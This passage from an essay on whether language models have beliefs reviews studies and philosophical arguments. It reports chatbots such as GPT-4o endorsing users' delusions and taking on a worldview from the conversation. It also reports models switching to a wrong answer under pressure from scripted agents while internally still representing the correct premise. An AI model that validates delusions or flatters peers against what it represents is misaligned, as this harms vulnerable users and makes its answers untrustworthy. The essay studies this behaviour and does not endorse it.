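| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
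| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant replied more carefully when given the same conversation. Nicholls and colleagues describe GPT-4o as inheriting a worldview from the dialogue, and the other two as evaluating the dialogue as evidence. They collected only one reply to most messages, and all five models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

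In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models with transcripts from real users. Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions at a rate of 12 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 32 per cent and Grok 4.20 at 62 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, had a rate of 60 per cent, so a developer can reduce the problem considerably from one version to the next.

Superstition in the ordinary sense appears in such conversations too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of 19 users, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. Six of the logs included rituals, and four users felt they had supernatural powers.

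A chatbot that encourages one user's delusion may contradict it in another conversation. When Lee asked GPT-4o about consciousness with no earlier conversation, it denied being conscious. After all 116 turns of conversation, it called itself "an emergent mind". These statements can't both express one settled belief.

### Whether anyone is doing the believing

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that language models have beliefs in the full sense. They start from what a model visibly does, such as answering questions, and argue that this involves knowledge and that knowledge involves belief. In their view, the fact that a model works by predicting words is not enough to dismiss this argument. If they are right, the ordinary Gemma could really doubt that vampires exist.

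Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare language model doesn't really believe anything, because it only models which words are likely to follow which. In his account, a believer can also check a claim against the world and change its mind. On this view, the supernatural survey measured which answers are likely in a given context, and a bare model could not be superstitious in the strict sense, whatever it wrote.

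In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues proposed treating a chatbot as playing a character. An actor playing Hamlet can talk to a ghost on stage without believing in ghosts. Nicholls and colleagues take a similar approach. They use words such as "recognising" for what models do because these words help predict the models' behaviour, and they cite recent work that explains AI assistants in terms of the traits of the characters they simulate.

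The character view could also explain the steering result. Machines that announce they are conscious are familiar characters in fiction, and such a character might well believe in spirits too. If steering makes a model play that character, it could change what the model says about ghosts without changing what it represents as true. This is only a conjecture, but it also fits Grok's habit of answering in the genre of the question.

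### Four tests of the survey answers

If a model has a belief, its answers should express that belief however someone words the question. The belief should also be consistent with the model's other answers and affect what the model does. A representationalist would add that something inside the model must represent the belief.

The supernatural survey used one wording for each item, so the 100 repetitions show only that the answers were stable under that wording. The questions about God are more revealing because Kim and colleagues asked them in different ways. If the scale really ran from 1 to 6, the ordinary models' 4.58 is 72 per cent of the way from disbelief to certainty. In another part of the study, the researchers didn't let the models reason before answering and told them they could decline by choosing a neutral option. The ordinary models then averaged 0.03 on a scale from −1 to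 1, almost exactly in the middle. Some of this gap may come from the confusion over scales, but the answers don't look like a firm opinion.

The ordinary models' answers also fit together poorly. Their answers on life after death averaged −0.73, where −1 is a definite no. Yet they rated communicating with the dead 1.27 out of 3, only slightly below the middle of that scale, even though it is possible only if the dead survive in some form. The formats differed here as well, so this is weak evidence of incoherence. The steered models' answers leaned towards "yes" on both, which is more consistent, but a general habit of saying yes would produce the same agreement.

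Kim and colleagues did not test whether the models' answers affect their actions. Someone could put a steered model in charge of a clinic's budget and see whether it buys crystals or antibiotics. If it bought antibiotics every time, it would be hard to count its 2.12 for crystal healing as a belief. Its purchases might well differ from its survey answers, since the models in *Agent-ValueBench* ranked values differently in multiple-choice questions than in tasks. Actions would not show whether a model believes in God, though, because an agent could worship as a wager without believing.

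The best evidence on internal representation comes from an experiment with geography questions. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four open models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out "Spain", a word that never appears in the conversation. After a model answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". The models switched to the wrong answer 8 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

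Ni and Zou examined each model's internal activity as it began to give the wrong answer. They checked whether the unspoken word behind the original answer was among the 100 words that this activity pointed to most strongly. In Qwen3.5-4B, that word was in the top 100 more often than an unrelated word, by 85 percentage points. The difference was 22 points in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma 4 E4B and 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. When Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer from it, the difference in Llama rose to 25 points, so Llama did not need to copy traces of the word from that answer.

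So a model can say "Rome" while it still represents Spain. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise rather than a belief. That caution is reasonable because three of the models also represented the country behind the other agents' answer, and nobody believes that the Sagrada Familia is in both Spain and Italy. A representation is a better candidate for a belief if it influences what the model does. Strengthening the original word restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma.

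Kim and colleagues showed that an internal pattern linked to claims of consciousness affects what a model says about vampires. They did not check whether the model represents vampires as real or fictional. If a steered model said that vampires probably exist but still represented them as fictional and relied on that representation when carrying out tasks, it would be better described as playing a part than as believing in vampires.
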